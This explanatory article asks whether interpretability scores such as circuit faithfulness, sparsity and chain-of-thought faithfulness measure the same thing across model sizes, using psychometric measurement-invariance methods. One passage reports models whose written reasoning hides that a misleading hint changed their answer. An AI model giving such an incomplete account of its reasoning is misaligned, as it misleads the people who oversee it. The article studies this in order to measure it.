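# Do interpretability metrics measure the same thing across model sizes and families?

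## Interpretability scores and why they are compared between models

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a model has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. Researchers propose explanations of a model's behaviour and score the quality of each explanation, usually with a single number. They then often compare scores from different models. Suppose an explanation of some behaviour scores 0.85 in a small model, and an explanation of the same behaviour scores 0.85 in a model thirty times as large. The two explanations are equally good only if 0.85 represents the same quality in both models, which the score alone does not guarantee.

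In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) searched four language models for the internal parts that handle animacy, the distinction between living agents and inanimate things. In each model, they kept the smallest set of parts that scored at least 85% on a measure of faithfulness. They found such a set in both GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Qwen 3 4B, which has about 4 billion. They then tested the sets on sentences from another collection. The two complete models gave correct answers 85% and 84% of the time. The parts kept from GPT-2 Small gave correct answers 95% of the time, but the parts kept from Qwen 3 did so only 33% of the time.

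### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Most language models are transformers, which process the input through a series of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, and the length of that list is the model's width. Activations are the numbers a model computes for a particular input, while its parameters stay the same across inputs. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and a width of 768. Larger models usually have more parameters, more layers and a greater width, so models of different sizes tend to differ in several ways at once.

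*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two main kinds of component in each layer. Attention heads move information between token positions, then a block called a multi-layer perceptron transforms the information at each position separately. Every component reads the running list of numbers and adds its output to it, so the final state is a sum of contributions. This lets researchers examine a transformer piece by piece.

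Training lowers cross-entropy loss. The loss at each position in a text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the overall loss is the average over positions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The model computes these probabilities from raw numbers called logits, one for each possible token, and many interpretability scores use logits directly. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and readers may treat this text as an explanation of the answer.

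### What the scores are for

The animacy study looked for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour. They can test this by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and seeing how the output changes. Using the value from another input is also called patching.

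Punzo and colleagues worked with pairs of prompts that differ in one verb. "The victim was examined by the" should be followed by a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" should be followed by a thing or an event. For each prompt, they took the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people and subtracted the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns. They then ran the model on the second prompt but inserted the first prompt's activations along the circuit's connections only. The score measures how far this moved the output from the second prompt's value (0) to the first prompt's value (1), so a circuit that scores 0.85 carries 85% of the difference.

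This is a faithfulness score, which measures how closely an explanation matches the computation inside the model. Researchers also use two other groups of scores.

Recovery scores measure how much of a behaviour or mechanism an explanation restores. The standard example is "loss recovered", which is used for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units, called latents, out of a large dictionary. Zeroing a layer raises the model's loss, and loss recovered is the share of that increase avoided by using the SAE's rebuilt activations instead. Recovery can also mean mechanism recovery, the share of a known circuit that a search method finds. A good faithfulness score does not guarantee that the right circuit was chosen. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that all three faithfulness scores it tested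 ranked some pairs of circuits in the wrong order. Recovery scores also overlap with faithfulness scores, since the animacy circuit's faithfulness is itself a share of behaviour restored.

Sparsity scores measure how few parts an explanation needs. For an SAE, the score is usually L0, the average number of latents active on an input. For a circuit, it can be the percentage of connections kept. Sparsity means little by itself, because an explanation with no parts would be the sparsest, so researchers tend to fix either sparsity or a score such as faithfulness and measure the other. When Punzo and colleagues fixed faithfulness at 85% or just above, the circuit for Qwen 3 kept 1.74% of the model's connections, and the circuits for the other three models kept between 7% and 13%.

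The procedure therefore produced the near-tie at 85%, and the difference between the models appeared in the sparsity score. The same thing happens in *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies how models close brackets in code. For one task with two brackets, circuits in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9b both have a faithfulness of 0.90, even though the GPT-2 XL circuit keeps 8,179 attention heads (counting a head separately at each token position) and the Pythia-6.9b circuit keeps five.

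### One word, several kinds of faithfulness

So far, "faithfulness" has meant the faithfulness of a circuit, which researchers test by changing activations inside the model. The word has at least two other common uses.

An attribution ranks the features of an input, such as the words of a sentence, by their importance to the model's output. To test one, researchers typically delete the highest-ranked words and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. This test involves only inputs and outputs, so an attribution can pass it without showing how the model's heads or layers use those words.

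The third use concerns a model's written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure in which a model changes its answer to match a misleading hint added to the question, but its chain of thought stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. Here the explanation is the model's own text, which may leave out how the model reached its answer. A high score for a circuit is not evidence about whether the written reasoning is complete, and researchers may have found no circuit in a model that mentions every hint.

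Even within one of these uses, the scores can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examined eight exact procedures for scoring the faithfulness of attributions or selected passages of the input. It rewrote each procedure as a choice of altered inputs to compare with the original, a rule for which responses count in the explanation's favour, and a way to combine the results. The procedures fall into three groups. Some require the importance values to predict or track how the output changes. Others require that disturbing the important features changes the output. The rest require the important features to be enough to support the output, or require that disturbing the remaining features leaves it unchanged.

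A small constructed example shows how much interpretability criteria can disagree. The model has four on/off features and outputs 20 when all are on. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Three explanations of the model are scored on three criteria. Infidelity is the average squared error when an explanation's importance values are used to predict those four drops. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the explanation's two top-ranked features stay on, and comprehensiveness is the drop when only those two are switched off.

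| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. Explanation A perfectly predicts the drop in output from removing any single feature, but its top two features alone support an output of only 1 because the features interact. Neither result is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to the requirement itself, because an explanation that singles out two features does not settle whether the output depends on them or whether they are enough to produce it. Both readings are accurate in their own terms, so the choice between them has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

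Measures of written reasoning have the same problem. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, trained models to do better on one faithfulness test and checked whether they also did better on others. Some of the tests edit the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes; others make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step. Gains on one editing test did not consistently come with gains on the other tests, and Sun concludes that the tests measure different aspects of faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work by Parcalabescu and Frank, who found that different measures gave different results on the same data. A claim that a model's explanations are "80% faithful" is therefore incomplete unless it names the test.

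### Where a comparison between models can go wrong

Researchers still have good reasons to compare scores across models. Circuit searches are resource-intensive, and much of the early work used GPT-2 Small, so people want to know whether the methods work on models that matter in practice. Barez and colleagues also raise the safety concern that the gap between what models do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. Checking whether it is widening requires a score that stays comparable as models change.

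A score that works well within one model may not be comparable between models. When Shanklin and colleagues rewrite a criterion, they treat two versions as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and they let the multiple and the constant vary from model to model. This is harmless for their purpose, since every explanation of a given output keeps its rank, but it makes scores from two different models impossible to compare.

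A comparison can mislead in three ways. One is that the construct, the property the score should measure, differs between the models. This may be true of the animacy circuits. When Punzo and colleagues kept the prompts but changed the target words from common nouns to names, the circuit in Llama 3.2 3B still had a faithfulness of 0.91, while Qwen 3's fell to 0.60 and GPT-2 Small's to 0.53. One reading is that the original faithfulness of 85% reflected a fairly general mechanism in Llama and something closer to a fit to particular words in GPT-2 Small. The tests also differed from the start, because the main experiment tested each model only on the prompt pairs it got right, which were 4,721 of 9,532 for GPT-2 Small and 4,300 for Qwen 3.

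A score may also measure the same property in two models but have a different starting point or slope in each. The starting point is the score of an explanation with none of the property, and the slope is how much the score rises as the explanation improves. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows this problem for a common attribution score, which averages the fall in a model's output as features are removed in order of importance. The score's lowest and highest possible values depend on the model. If they were 0.1 and 0.4 in one model and 0.3 and 0.9 in another (invented figures), a score of 0.35 would be close to the best possible in the first and close to the worst in the second.

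Finally, a score may be noisier in one model than in another, varying more from sample to sample, which makes chance differences in the noisier model look real. If researchers keep the first circuit to pass 85%, a noisier score will also tend to pass sooner by luck, so the noisier model will seem to need a smaller circuit. Punzo and colleagues repeated their search with three samples of prompts and got the same faithfulness at the same circuit size each time, so noise is unlikely to explain their results. In psychometrics, the study of how tests measure people, the condition that excludes all three problems is called measurement invariance, and it has several levels.

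Some prominent claims depend on interpretability scores measuring the same thing in the models being compared. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained models with a built-in module that routes predictions through concepts, most of them learned and about 33,000 named in advance. All four of their interpretability scores improved over a thousandfold range of training compute, and they conclude that, by these scores, the model becomes easier to understand as it grows. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compares eleven image models under five explanation methods and finds that larger models do not consistently get better localisation scores.

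The conclusion of Madsen and colleagues holds only if each score means the same in a small model as in a large one. It may not, because the concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters at the 10-million size and about 4% at 8 billion. Madsen and colleagues note that the module's large share raises the prediction loss of the smallest models. If it also lowers their interpretability scores, part of the improvement with size comes from the decrease in that share.

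## Measurement invariance and how it is tested

Psychometricians developed the theory of measurement invariance for tests and questionnaires. They study constructs that nobody can observe directly, such as verbal ability or attitudes to immigration. They infer a person's level on a construct from several indicators, which are observed scores such as the answer to a question. Researchers can compare two countries on a construct only if the indicators respond to it in the same way in both.

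Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, states the condition formally, using a definition by Mellenbergh. Let x be the observed scores, w the level of the construct, and v the variable that separates the groups, such as sex or country. The scores are measurement invariant with respect to v if, for all values of the three,

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

F is a probability distribution and the bar means "given". Once the construct level is known, the group adds no information about the score. For example, two people with the same verbal ability have the same chance of getting any particular score, whichever group they belong to.

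Under this definition, groups can differ in their average scores, as long as the difference comes from the construct. Whether a test is invariant also depends on how the groups are chosen. Meredith points out that a test may be invariant between men and women but not between age groups within each sex. The groups may also be generations, as in research on the Flynn effect (the long rise in IQ scores), or AI models of different sizes.

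### The factor model

The full definition covers every feature of the distribution, which makes it hard to check. Researchers usually work with a simpler model, in which each indicator depends on the construct along a straight line:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is a person's score on one indicator and η (eta) is the person's level of the construct. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected score when η is zero. The loading λ (lambda) is the slope, or how much the expected score rises when η rises by one unit. The last term, ε (epsilon), is the part of the score that the construct does not explain. It averages zero and includes random error and influences specific to that indicator. Each indicator has its own intercept, loading and error variance, and without invariance these can differ between groups.

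Suppose an indicator has τ = 0.60 and λ = 0.20 in group A, but τ = 0.75 and λ = 0.10 in group B.

| Construct level | Expected score in A | Expected score in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.80 corresponds to a construct level of 1 in A and 0.5 in B. If the average level is 1 in A and 0.9 in B, the average scores are 0.80 and 0.84, so the group with less of the construct appears to have more. Gains are misleading as well, because a score increase of 0.10 reflects a gain of half a unit in A and a whole unit in B. Equal scores mean equal levels only at a level of 1.5, where the two lines cross.

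Researchers could not detect this from one indicator, because there are only a mean and a variance per group, while the model has five unknowns: the intercept, the loading, the error variance, and the construct's own mean and variance. Additional indicators help because their covariances depend on the loadings. If the errors are unrelated, the covariance of indicators 1 and 2 is λ₁λ₂ψ, where ψ (psi) is the variance of the construct. With three indicators, dividing the covariance of 1 and 3 by the covariance of 2 and 3 gives the ratio of the first two loadings, λ₁/λ₂. Researchers can then check whether such ratios are the same in both groups.

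### Four levels of invariance

Psychometricians distinguish four levels, each of which adds a requirement to the one before. The second column gives their own names.

| Level | Usual name | What the groups share |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Configural | The same indicators reflect the same construct |
| Equal-loading | Metric or weak | Also the loadings λ |
| Equal-intercept | Scalar or strong | Also the intercepts τ |
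| Strict | Strict | Also the variances of the errors ε |

Configural invariance permits no numerical comparison, according to *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, a review by Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023). It can also hold when a test measures different constructs in different groups. For example, three arithmetic problems written as short stories could measure arithmetic among fluent readers and mostly reading among people still learning the language. A single-construct model would fit both groups because the three scores would rise and fall together in each.

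With equal loadings, a unit of the construct has the same effect on the scores in every group. Researchers can then compare associations across groups, such as how much attitudes to immigration change with each year of age, provided that age affects the answers only through the attitude. They can also compare differences within groups, because a gap of 0.10 between two members of A represents the same gap in the construct as a gap of 0.10 between two members of B. They still cannot compare the groups' averages, because the intercepts may differ. If both loadings in the example were 0.20 and the intercepts stayed at 0.60 and 0.75, everyone in B would score 0.15 more than a member of A with the same level of the construct.

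If the intercepts are also equal, the difference between two group means is their shared loading, λ, times the difference in their average construct levels. Leitgöb and colleagues therefore treat equal intercepts as the requirement for comparing means. They say most applied studies do not test strict invariance because it has no direct consequences for comparing means or associations.

Error variance matters more when somebody has to choose between individuals. Suppose two candidates from different groups have the same ability and the same expected score of 0.80, and the pass mark is 0.85. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the first candidate's group and 0.10 in the second's, the first candidate passes 16% of the time and the second 31%. Meredith calls this unfair and argues that fair selection requires strict invariance.

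### Testing the levels in order

The standard method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher specifies which indicators belong to which construct, and software finds the parameter values that best reproduce the observed means and covariances in all groups at once. The researcher then fits a series of models:

1. The configural model has the same structure in each group but lets all the loadings, intercepts and error variances differ. If it fits badly, the test stops here.
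2. The second model forces each indicator's loading to be equal across groups.
3. The third also forces the intercepts to be equal.
4. The fourth, if the researcher wants it, does the same for the error variances.

These models are nested: each is a special case of the one before. Adding a constraint therefore cannot improve the fit, and the test is whether it makes the fit much worse. Misfit is traditionally measured with a chi-square statistic, which should rise by about one per added constraint, on average, if the new constraints are true. With a large sample, however, even a trivial difference between groups produces a statistically significant rise.

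Researchers therefore also look at indices that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how far a model improves on a baseline in which the indicators are unrelated, with 1 as the best value. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's degrees of freedom, and lower is better. *Determinants of higher education teachers' intention to use technology-based exams* reports Chen's 2007 recommendation that CFI fall by no more than 0.010 and RMSEA rise by no more than 0.015 at each step. A third index, the standardized root mean square residual (SRMR), summarises the gaps between observed and predicted correlations, and may rise by up to 0.030 when the loadings are made equal.

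For equal intercepts, that study puts the SRMR limit at 0.015, but *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* uses 0.010 and notes that there is no consensus on the best indices or cut-offs. *Numeracy and COVID-19* applied the testing sequence to its measures across countries, and *Measurement invariance of the inventory of Callous‑Unemotional traits in different age groups* applied it to a questionnaire across four age groups in Germany.

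| Model | CFI, numeracy study | Change | CFI, callous-unemotional study | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.993 | | 0.934 | |
| Equal loadings | 0.992 | −0.001 | 0.912 | −0.022 |
| Equal intercepts | 0.983 | −0.009 | 0.805 | −0.107 |
| Strict | 0.979 | −0.004 | | |

The numeracy measures pass every step, though equal intercepts pass narrowly. CFI falls by 0.009, and RMSEA rises by exactly 0.015. Chi-square rises by 117 for 12 added constraints, so a researcher using that statistic alone would have rejected equal intercepts. In the other study, the two indices give different results for equal loadings. RMSEA rises by only 0.005, which is within the limit, but CFI falls by more than twice what Chen allows. The researchers cautiously accepted only configural invariance. Equal intercepts fail on both indices, so the questionnaire's averages cannot show whether teenagers are more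 callous than small children.

The cut-offs are rules of thumb, and how well they work depends on the setting. The OECD, which runs the PISA school tests, finds that they normally work well for comparing a few groups but can work poorly for comparing many countries. In its large surveys, the data often meet the standard for equal loadings, but the standard for equal intercepts appears too strict.

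### Fixing the unit, and what a bad reference does

A construct has no natural unit or zero point. Doubling every person's η and halving every loading leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding a constant to η and lowering the intercepts to compensate. Data can't settle these choices, so the researcher has to fix the unit and zero point before the model has a unique solution, a step known as identification. One option is to set the construct's mean to 0 and its variance to 1 in one group, and the equality constraints then put the other groups on the same scale. Another way to fix the unit is to choose a reference indicator and set its loading to 1.

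Setting the reference loading to 1 in every group distorts the comparison if that loading really differs between groups. Suppose three indicators have true loadings of 1, 1 and 1 in group A and 0.5, 1 and 1 in group B. If the first indicator is the reference, fixing its loading at 1 doubles the unit in which group B's construct is measured. The loadings in B become 1, 2 and 2, and the construct's standard deviation appears half as large as it really is. The first indicator therefore looks invariant, while the other two wrongly appear to differ between groups.

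The same problem arises with intercepts. Suppose that all loadings are 0.20, the groups have equal construct levels, and only the first indicator's intercept differs, being 0.15 higher in B. A researcher who assumes this intercept is equal will estimate B's average construct level as 0.75 units too high (0.15 / 0.20). The intercepts of the other two indicators will then seem 0.15 lower in B.

The choice of reference indicator does not affect a test of whether all the loadings are equal, as long as the researcher fixes the unit in only one group. It does matter for finding which indicator is responsible when that test fails. Researchers cannot test a single loading by itself, because a model with one loading held equal fits exactly as well as the configural model. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, compared mood ratings from Minnesota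 and China. They treated a common scale as the first problem to solve, and establishing one requires at least some indicators to be invariant.

### Differential item functioning and anchors

Many test items have only two outcomes, such as right and wrong, and a straight line describes them poorly. Item response theory uses a curve instead. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

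P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(η − b)))

The difficulty b is the construct level at which a person has a 50% chance of success, and it corresponds to the intercept. The discrimination a is how steeply that chance rises around b, and it corresponds to the loading.

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people with equal levels of the construct have different chances of success in different groups. Suppose the item's discrimination, a, is 1 in both groups, but its difficulty, b, is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. People at level 0 then succeed 50% of the time in the first group and 38% in the second. This is uniform DIF, because the item is harder for the second group at every level. DIF is non-uniform if the discriminations differ, because the two groups' curves then cross and the item favours one group at low levels and the other at high levels. The lines in the earlier example cross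 in the same way.

A test for uniform DIF can also stay within the factor model. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a version that adds a direct effect of the group:

x = τ + λη + βg + ε

Here g is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If β (beta) differs from zero, group membership affects the answer even after the model accounts for the construct. The basic version assumes equal loadings, so it misses non-uniform DIF unless the researcher adds a term that multiplies η by g.

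To test for differential item functioning (DIF), researchers have to match people on a construct they cannot observe directly. They do this with anchor items, which they assume are free of DIF and use to put both groups on the same scale. This is circular because they need anchors to detect DIF, but need to know which items have DIF to choose the anchors. A common approach is to start with all the items as anchors, remove those that look biased, and repeat until the set stops changing. Leitgöb and colleagues also mention newer models that do not require choosing anchors in advance.

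None of these methods can detect a bias that affects every item equally, because they only identify items that behave differently from the others. If all ten items on a test are easier for group B by the same amount, the results look the same as if B had more of the construct. Agreement among items therefore doesn't rule out a shared bias, and detecting one requires information from outside the test.

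Meredith suggests that DIF probably comes from traits the test makers did not intend to measure. In one example, 86 women and 71 men took 12 cognitive tests, and a model that attributed all sex differences in scores to three general abilities fitted poorly. Meredith considers it almost certain that the difference on a test of general information was due to the men's higher level of education. Their extra schooling would have raised their scores on that test even compared with women of equal general ability.

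### When only some indicators are invariant

Survey data rarely support full invariance. One remedy is partial invariance, in which researchers keep the equality constraints for some indicators and let the others differ. Leitgöb and colleagues credit Byrne and colleagues, and Steenkamp and Baumgartner, with suggesting that two indicators with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough. Partial invariance proved insufficient in a few later studies, but it worked under various conditions in simulations by Pokropek and colleagues in 2019.

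Approximate invariance allows small differences between groups in every loading and intercept. In the Bayesian version, the researcher assumes that these differences follow a normal distribution around zero. With a variance of 0.01, about 95% of them would lie between −0.2 and 0.2. This method suits comparisons of many groups with many small differences that cancel out. If one indicator differs greatly between groups, the assumption pulls its estimate towards the average and pushes the estimates for the other indicators away from their true values.

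The alignment method starts from the configural model and keeps its fit. It then estimates the group means and variances that minimize non-invariance, assuming that most parameters are equal and only a few differ substantially.

The estimated difference between groups depends on which indicators the researcher assumes are unbiased. Suppose that three indicators have loadings of 1 in both groups, and that the groups have equal averages on the first two, but group B's average is 0.6 higher on the third. A researcher who uses partial invariance or alignment will conclude that the groups are equal and the third indicator is biased, because the first two agree. A researcher who weights all three equally will find that B is higher by 0.2. If the third is the only sound indicator, the true difference is 0.6. Researchers cannot tell from these data alone which conclusion is correct, so anyone who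 lets the third indicator's intercept differ between groups needs a reason to distrust that indicator beyond its disagreement with the others.

### Is invariance required?

Vandenberg and Lance (2000), in *A Review and Synthesis of the Measurement Invariance Literature*, call invariance "a logical prerequisite" for comparing groups and observe that organisational researchers rarely test it. In the factor model, when intercepts or loadings differ between groups, the gap between their average scores combines a difference in the construct with a difference in the measurement, and its size does not show how much comes from each. The measurement difference can even reverse the order of the groups, as in the example of groups A and B.

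Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that much of the failure in cross-cultural invariance tests comes from the arithmetic of scales with a fixed top and bottom. Methodologists often interpret failure as a sign that people in different cultures understand the questions differently. When half a population answers yes to a question, the variance of the answers is 0.25, but when 95% answer yes, it is less than 0.05. Low variance limits how much the answers to different questions can covary, so covariances shrink near the ends of the scale and loadings tend to shrink with them. Countries that are far apart on a construct, which are the ones researchers most want to compare, will therefore tend to fail the test for reasons unrelated to culture.

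Welzel would judge a measure by its relations with the variables it ought to predict. In a reply published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (Rudnev, 2016), he objects that scholars often discard constructs because their items lack internal coherence, even when the constructs have powerful "external linkages" with those variables.

Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree that relying narrowly on one statistical tool is a problem, but reject the alternative because scores can correlate as expected and still be biased. Adding 0.15 to every score in one country, for example, leaves all the correlations within that country unchanged. Across countries, a bias may even strengthen the expected correlation. If people in richer countries are more inclined to give the answer that counts as tolerant, the measured link between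 wealth and tolerance will be stronger than the real one. A correlation between countries already compares their scores, so it cannot independently show that those scores are comparable.

Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the mainstream*, answered their critics by proving mathematically and illustrating empirically that differences in group means on closed scales produce non-invariance. They conclude that the usual tests are inconclusive when groups have very different means. A failed test should therefore not be taken as proof of misunderstanding, but the scores are still not shown to be comparable. If a scale is compressed near the top, a gap of 0.05 there represents a larger difference in the construct than the same gap in the middle, whatever causes the compression. Many interpretability scores also have an upper limit.

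A more statistical objection is that comparisons remain meaningful without invariance. Critics argue that the difference between two groups can be an average over items that show different gaps, just as a drug can have a well-defined average effect even though it works better for some patients than for others. In their view, if everyone uses the same fixed questionnaire, it does not matter that another set of items would give another average. Some differences between items may also belong to the construct, and removing those items would change what the questionnaire measures. The critics add that partial and approximate invariance rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, as with the gaps of 0, 0 and 0.6.

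This defence is sound, but it supports only a limited claim. A researcher can truthfully report that group B scores 0.2 higher on average over three named items, even without invariance. But to claim that B has 0.2 more of the construct, the researcher needs a reason to think that the items' biases cancel out. Bratt, in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, similarly holds that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of countries on combined scores.

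Wu, Li and Zumbo argue that equal intercepts are not enough and that comparing constructs requires strict invariance. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, examine items with a few ordered categories, such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". They show that equal loadings and thresholds (the counterpart of intercepts for such items) do not always make average observed scores comparable, and that error variances can matter too.

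For individuals, Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that even strict invariance can fall short. Invariance ensures that people with the same construct level have the same expected score. A psychologist with two test results has the opposite problem, because the scores are known and the levels are not. With equal loadings and intercepts, the expected level of a person with a given total score is

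E(η | score) = ωC + (1 − ω)κ

The best estimate of a person's level is the weighted average ωC + (1 − ω)κ. Here C is the level that the score would indicate if there were no error, κ (kappa) is the average level in the person's group, and ω (omega) is the reliability, which is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the construct. The less reliable the test, the more weight the group average gets. If ω is 0.8 and two people both have C = 1, the expected level is 0.8 for the one whose group averages 0 and 0.9 for the one whose group averages 0.5. Equal scores imply equal expected levels throughout the range only if the groups also have equal means and reliabilities.

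Sočan applied this to a ten-item resilience questionnaire scored from 0 to 40. More educated people averaged 0.34 standard deviations higher in resilience, and the questionnaire's reliability was 0.79 for them and 0.84 for less educated people. Below a score of 32.8, a more educated person had a higher expected resilience than a less educated person with the same score, and above it the order reversed. The gap exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, Sočan's tentative limit for a negligible bias, only at scores of 12 or lower. Test designers cannot equalize two populations' averages, but they can reduce the bias by making the test more reliable. The bias disappears when ω is 1 in both groups.

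## Applying invariance tests to AI models

In a survey, people answer questions and belong to groups such as countries. Interpretability research has no predefined equivalents, so researchers have to decide what to treat as the respondents, the indicators (the survey's questions) and the groups before they can test for measurement invariance. Their choice determines which construct the test concerns and which failures it can detect.

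### Respondents, indicators and groups

In the standard setup for capability benchmarks, used in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) and most similar work, language models are the respondents, benchmark questions are the items, and the response is whether the model answered correctly. For interpretability scores, the respondents, items and responses can be defined in several ways.

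| Respondents | Indicators | Groups | What a test can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Several faithfulness scores | Individual models | Whether each score has the same loading and intercept in every model |
| Explanations | One score on many separate prompts | Individual models | Which prompts favour explanations of one model (DIF) |
| Models | Each model's average on several scores | Model families | Whether the scores relate to one another in the same way in each family |
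| Explanations | Several faithfulness scores | None, with log model size as a continuous variable | Whether loadings and intercepts drift as models grow |

If explanations are the respondents, the construct is the faithfulness of an explanation, and researchers can produce hundreds of explanations for each model. Behaviours can also be the respondents if each has one explanation per model. Either choice suits a test of whether a score of 0.85 means the same thing in two models. If models are the respondents, the construct is how well a model can be explained overall, and the sample is tiny. Qwen2.5, for example, comes in only seven sizes.

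The last arrangement replaces separate groups with a trend. Let s be the logarithm (base 10) of the number of parameters:

x = (τ₀ + τ₁s) + (λ₀ + λ₁s)η + ε

The score is invariant across sizes, apart from its error variance, if τ₁ and λ₁ are both zero. If τ₁ were 0.03, an explanation with η = 0 would score 0.09 higher in a model with a thousand times as many parameters, even though it was no more faithful. This approach needs fewer estimates than fitting a separate intercept and loading for every model, but it assumes that any drift is linear in the logarithm of parameter count.

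No published study appears to have run a factor analysis or DIF test of interpretability scores across models. The closest psychometric precedent is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), which concerns saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an image. It treats images as raters and saliency methods as tests, and tests whether the scores agree. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it found that the scores do not measure the same notion of fidelity. The study tested reliability in fixed models, so it does not show whether any score keeps its meaning in another model. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) did use factor analysis, and three factors accounted for 65.9% of the variance in seven ratings, but the ratings came from people and the study did not compare models.

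### What researchers have done with capability benchmarks

Work on capabilities is further along. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI models tests designed for humans, applies Meredith's definition of invariance to AI and uses a personality test as its example of missing invariance. Other researchers have looked for ways to separate model size from the construct.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. In an ordinary factor model, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and it rose with the number of parameters. Kearns suspected that this factor was largely a proxy for size. The alternative, called the structured capabilities model, has two stages:

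capability = w × log(number of parameters) + residual

task score = loading × capability + error

Each model has several capabilities, each with its own weight w. The residual lets two models of the same size differ in capability. Kearns also transformed the task scores so they could level off near chance and near 100%.

In the full model, the two largest factors explain 41% and 36% of the shared variance, so no single factor dominates. This seems to be due to the transformation, because a version with the transformation but no size term gives 41% and 37%. Including size improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which weigh fit against complexity, but CFI fell slightly, from 0.984 to 0.978. Kearns then used the estimated capabilities to predict results on tasks left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method based on principal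 components, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

The structured capabilities model separates size from capability, but it does not test invariance. It assumes that size affects task scores only through capabilities, so a small and a large AI model with equal capabilities have the same expected score on every task. A researcher could test this assumption by adding a direct effect of log size on one task at a time, just as the term βg adds a direct effect of group membership. The same structure would work for interpretability, with faithfulness in place of capability.

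DIF tests between developers or model families can also mislead when a benchmark measures several constructs. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) studied HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. After they matched 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on overall tendency to refuse, the two groups still responded differently to some requests. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched the models separately on direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. A statistical model with three separate abilities also predicted unseen responses better than any with one. Much of the apparent DIF may therefore have come from treating several constructs as one, though Stewart and colleagues cannot rule out real differences between developers. Analyses that combine faithfulness tests,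 such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, risk producing apparent DIF in the same way.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, had far more data, with between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks. They estimated how much each question favoured some families over others after adjusting for capability, then kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences. Rankings on these questions closely matched the full rankings, with correlations between 0.900 and 0.948. But on four of the benchmarks, between 31% and 47% of the cross-family pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other changed order, which was 17 to 29 percentage points more than when they kept random questions. On the fifth, no more pairs changed order than with random questions. No family gained consistently.

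### The Mechanistic Validity framework

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating claims about circuits, applies the idea of invariance to interpretability scores. It sorts existing methods under five types of validity, and invariance is a criterion for one of them, measurement validity. The framework introduces no new measurements.

*Mechanistic Validity* requires a method to give comparable results across model sizes and families (Criterion M2, Invariance). It suggests two checks. The first is to train a classifier to recognise a circuit's components from the weights of GPT-2 Small, then apply it to GPT-2 Medium or Pythia-160M. The classifier's F1, which combines the share of its picks that are correct with the share of the circuit's components it finds, should be well above chance. The second is to compare scores between prompt templates using Welch's ANOVA, a test for differences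 between averages. A method passes if the p-value is above 0.05. Under this criterion, researchers who have not tested invariance may not claim that a mechanism generalises across architectures.

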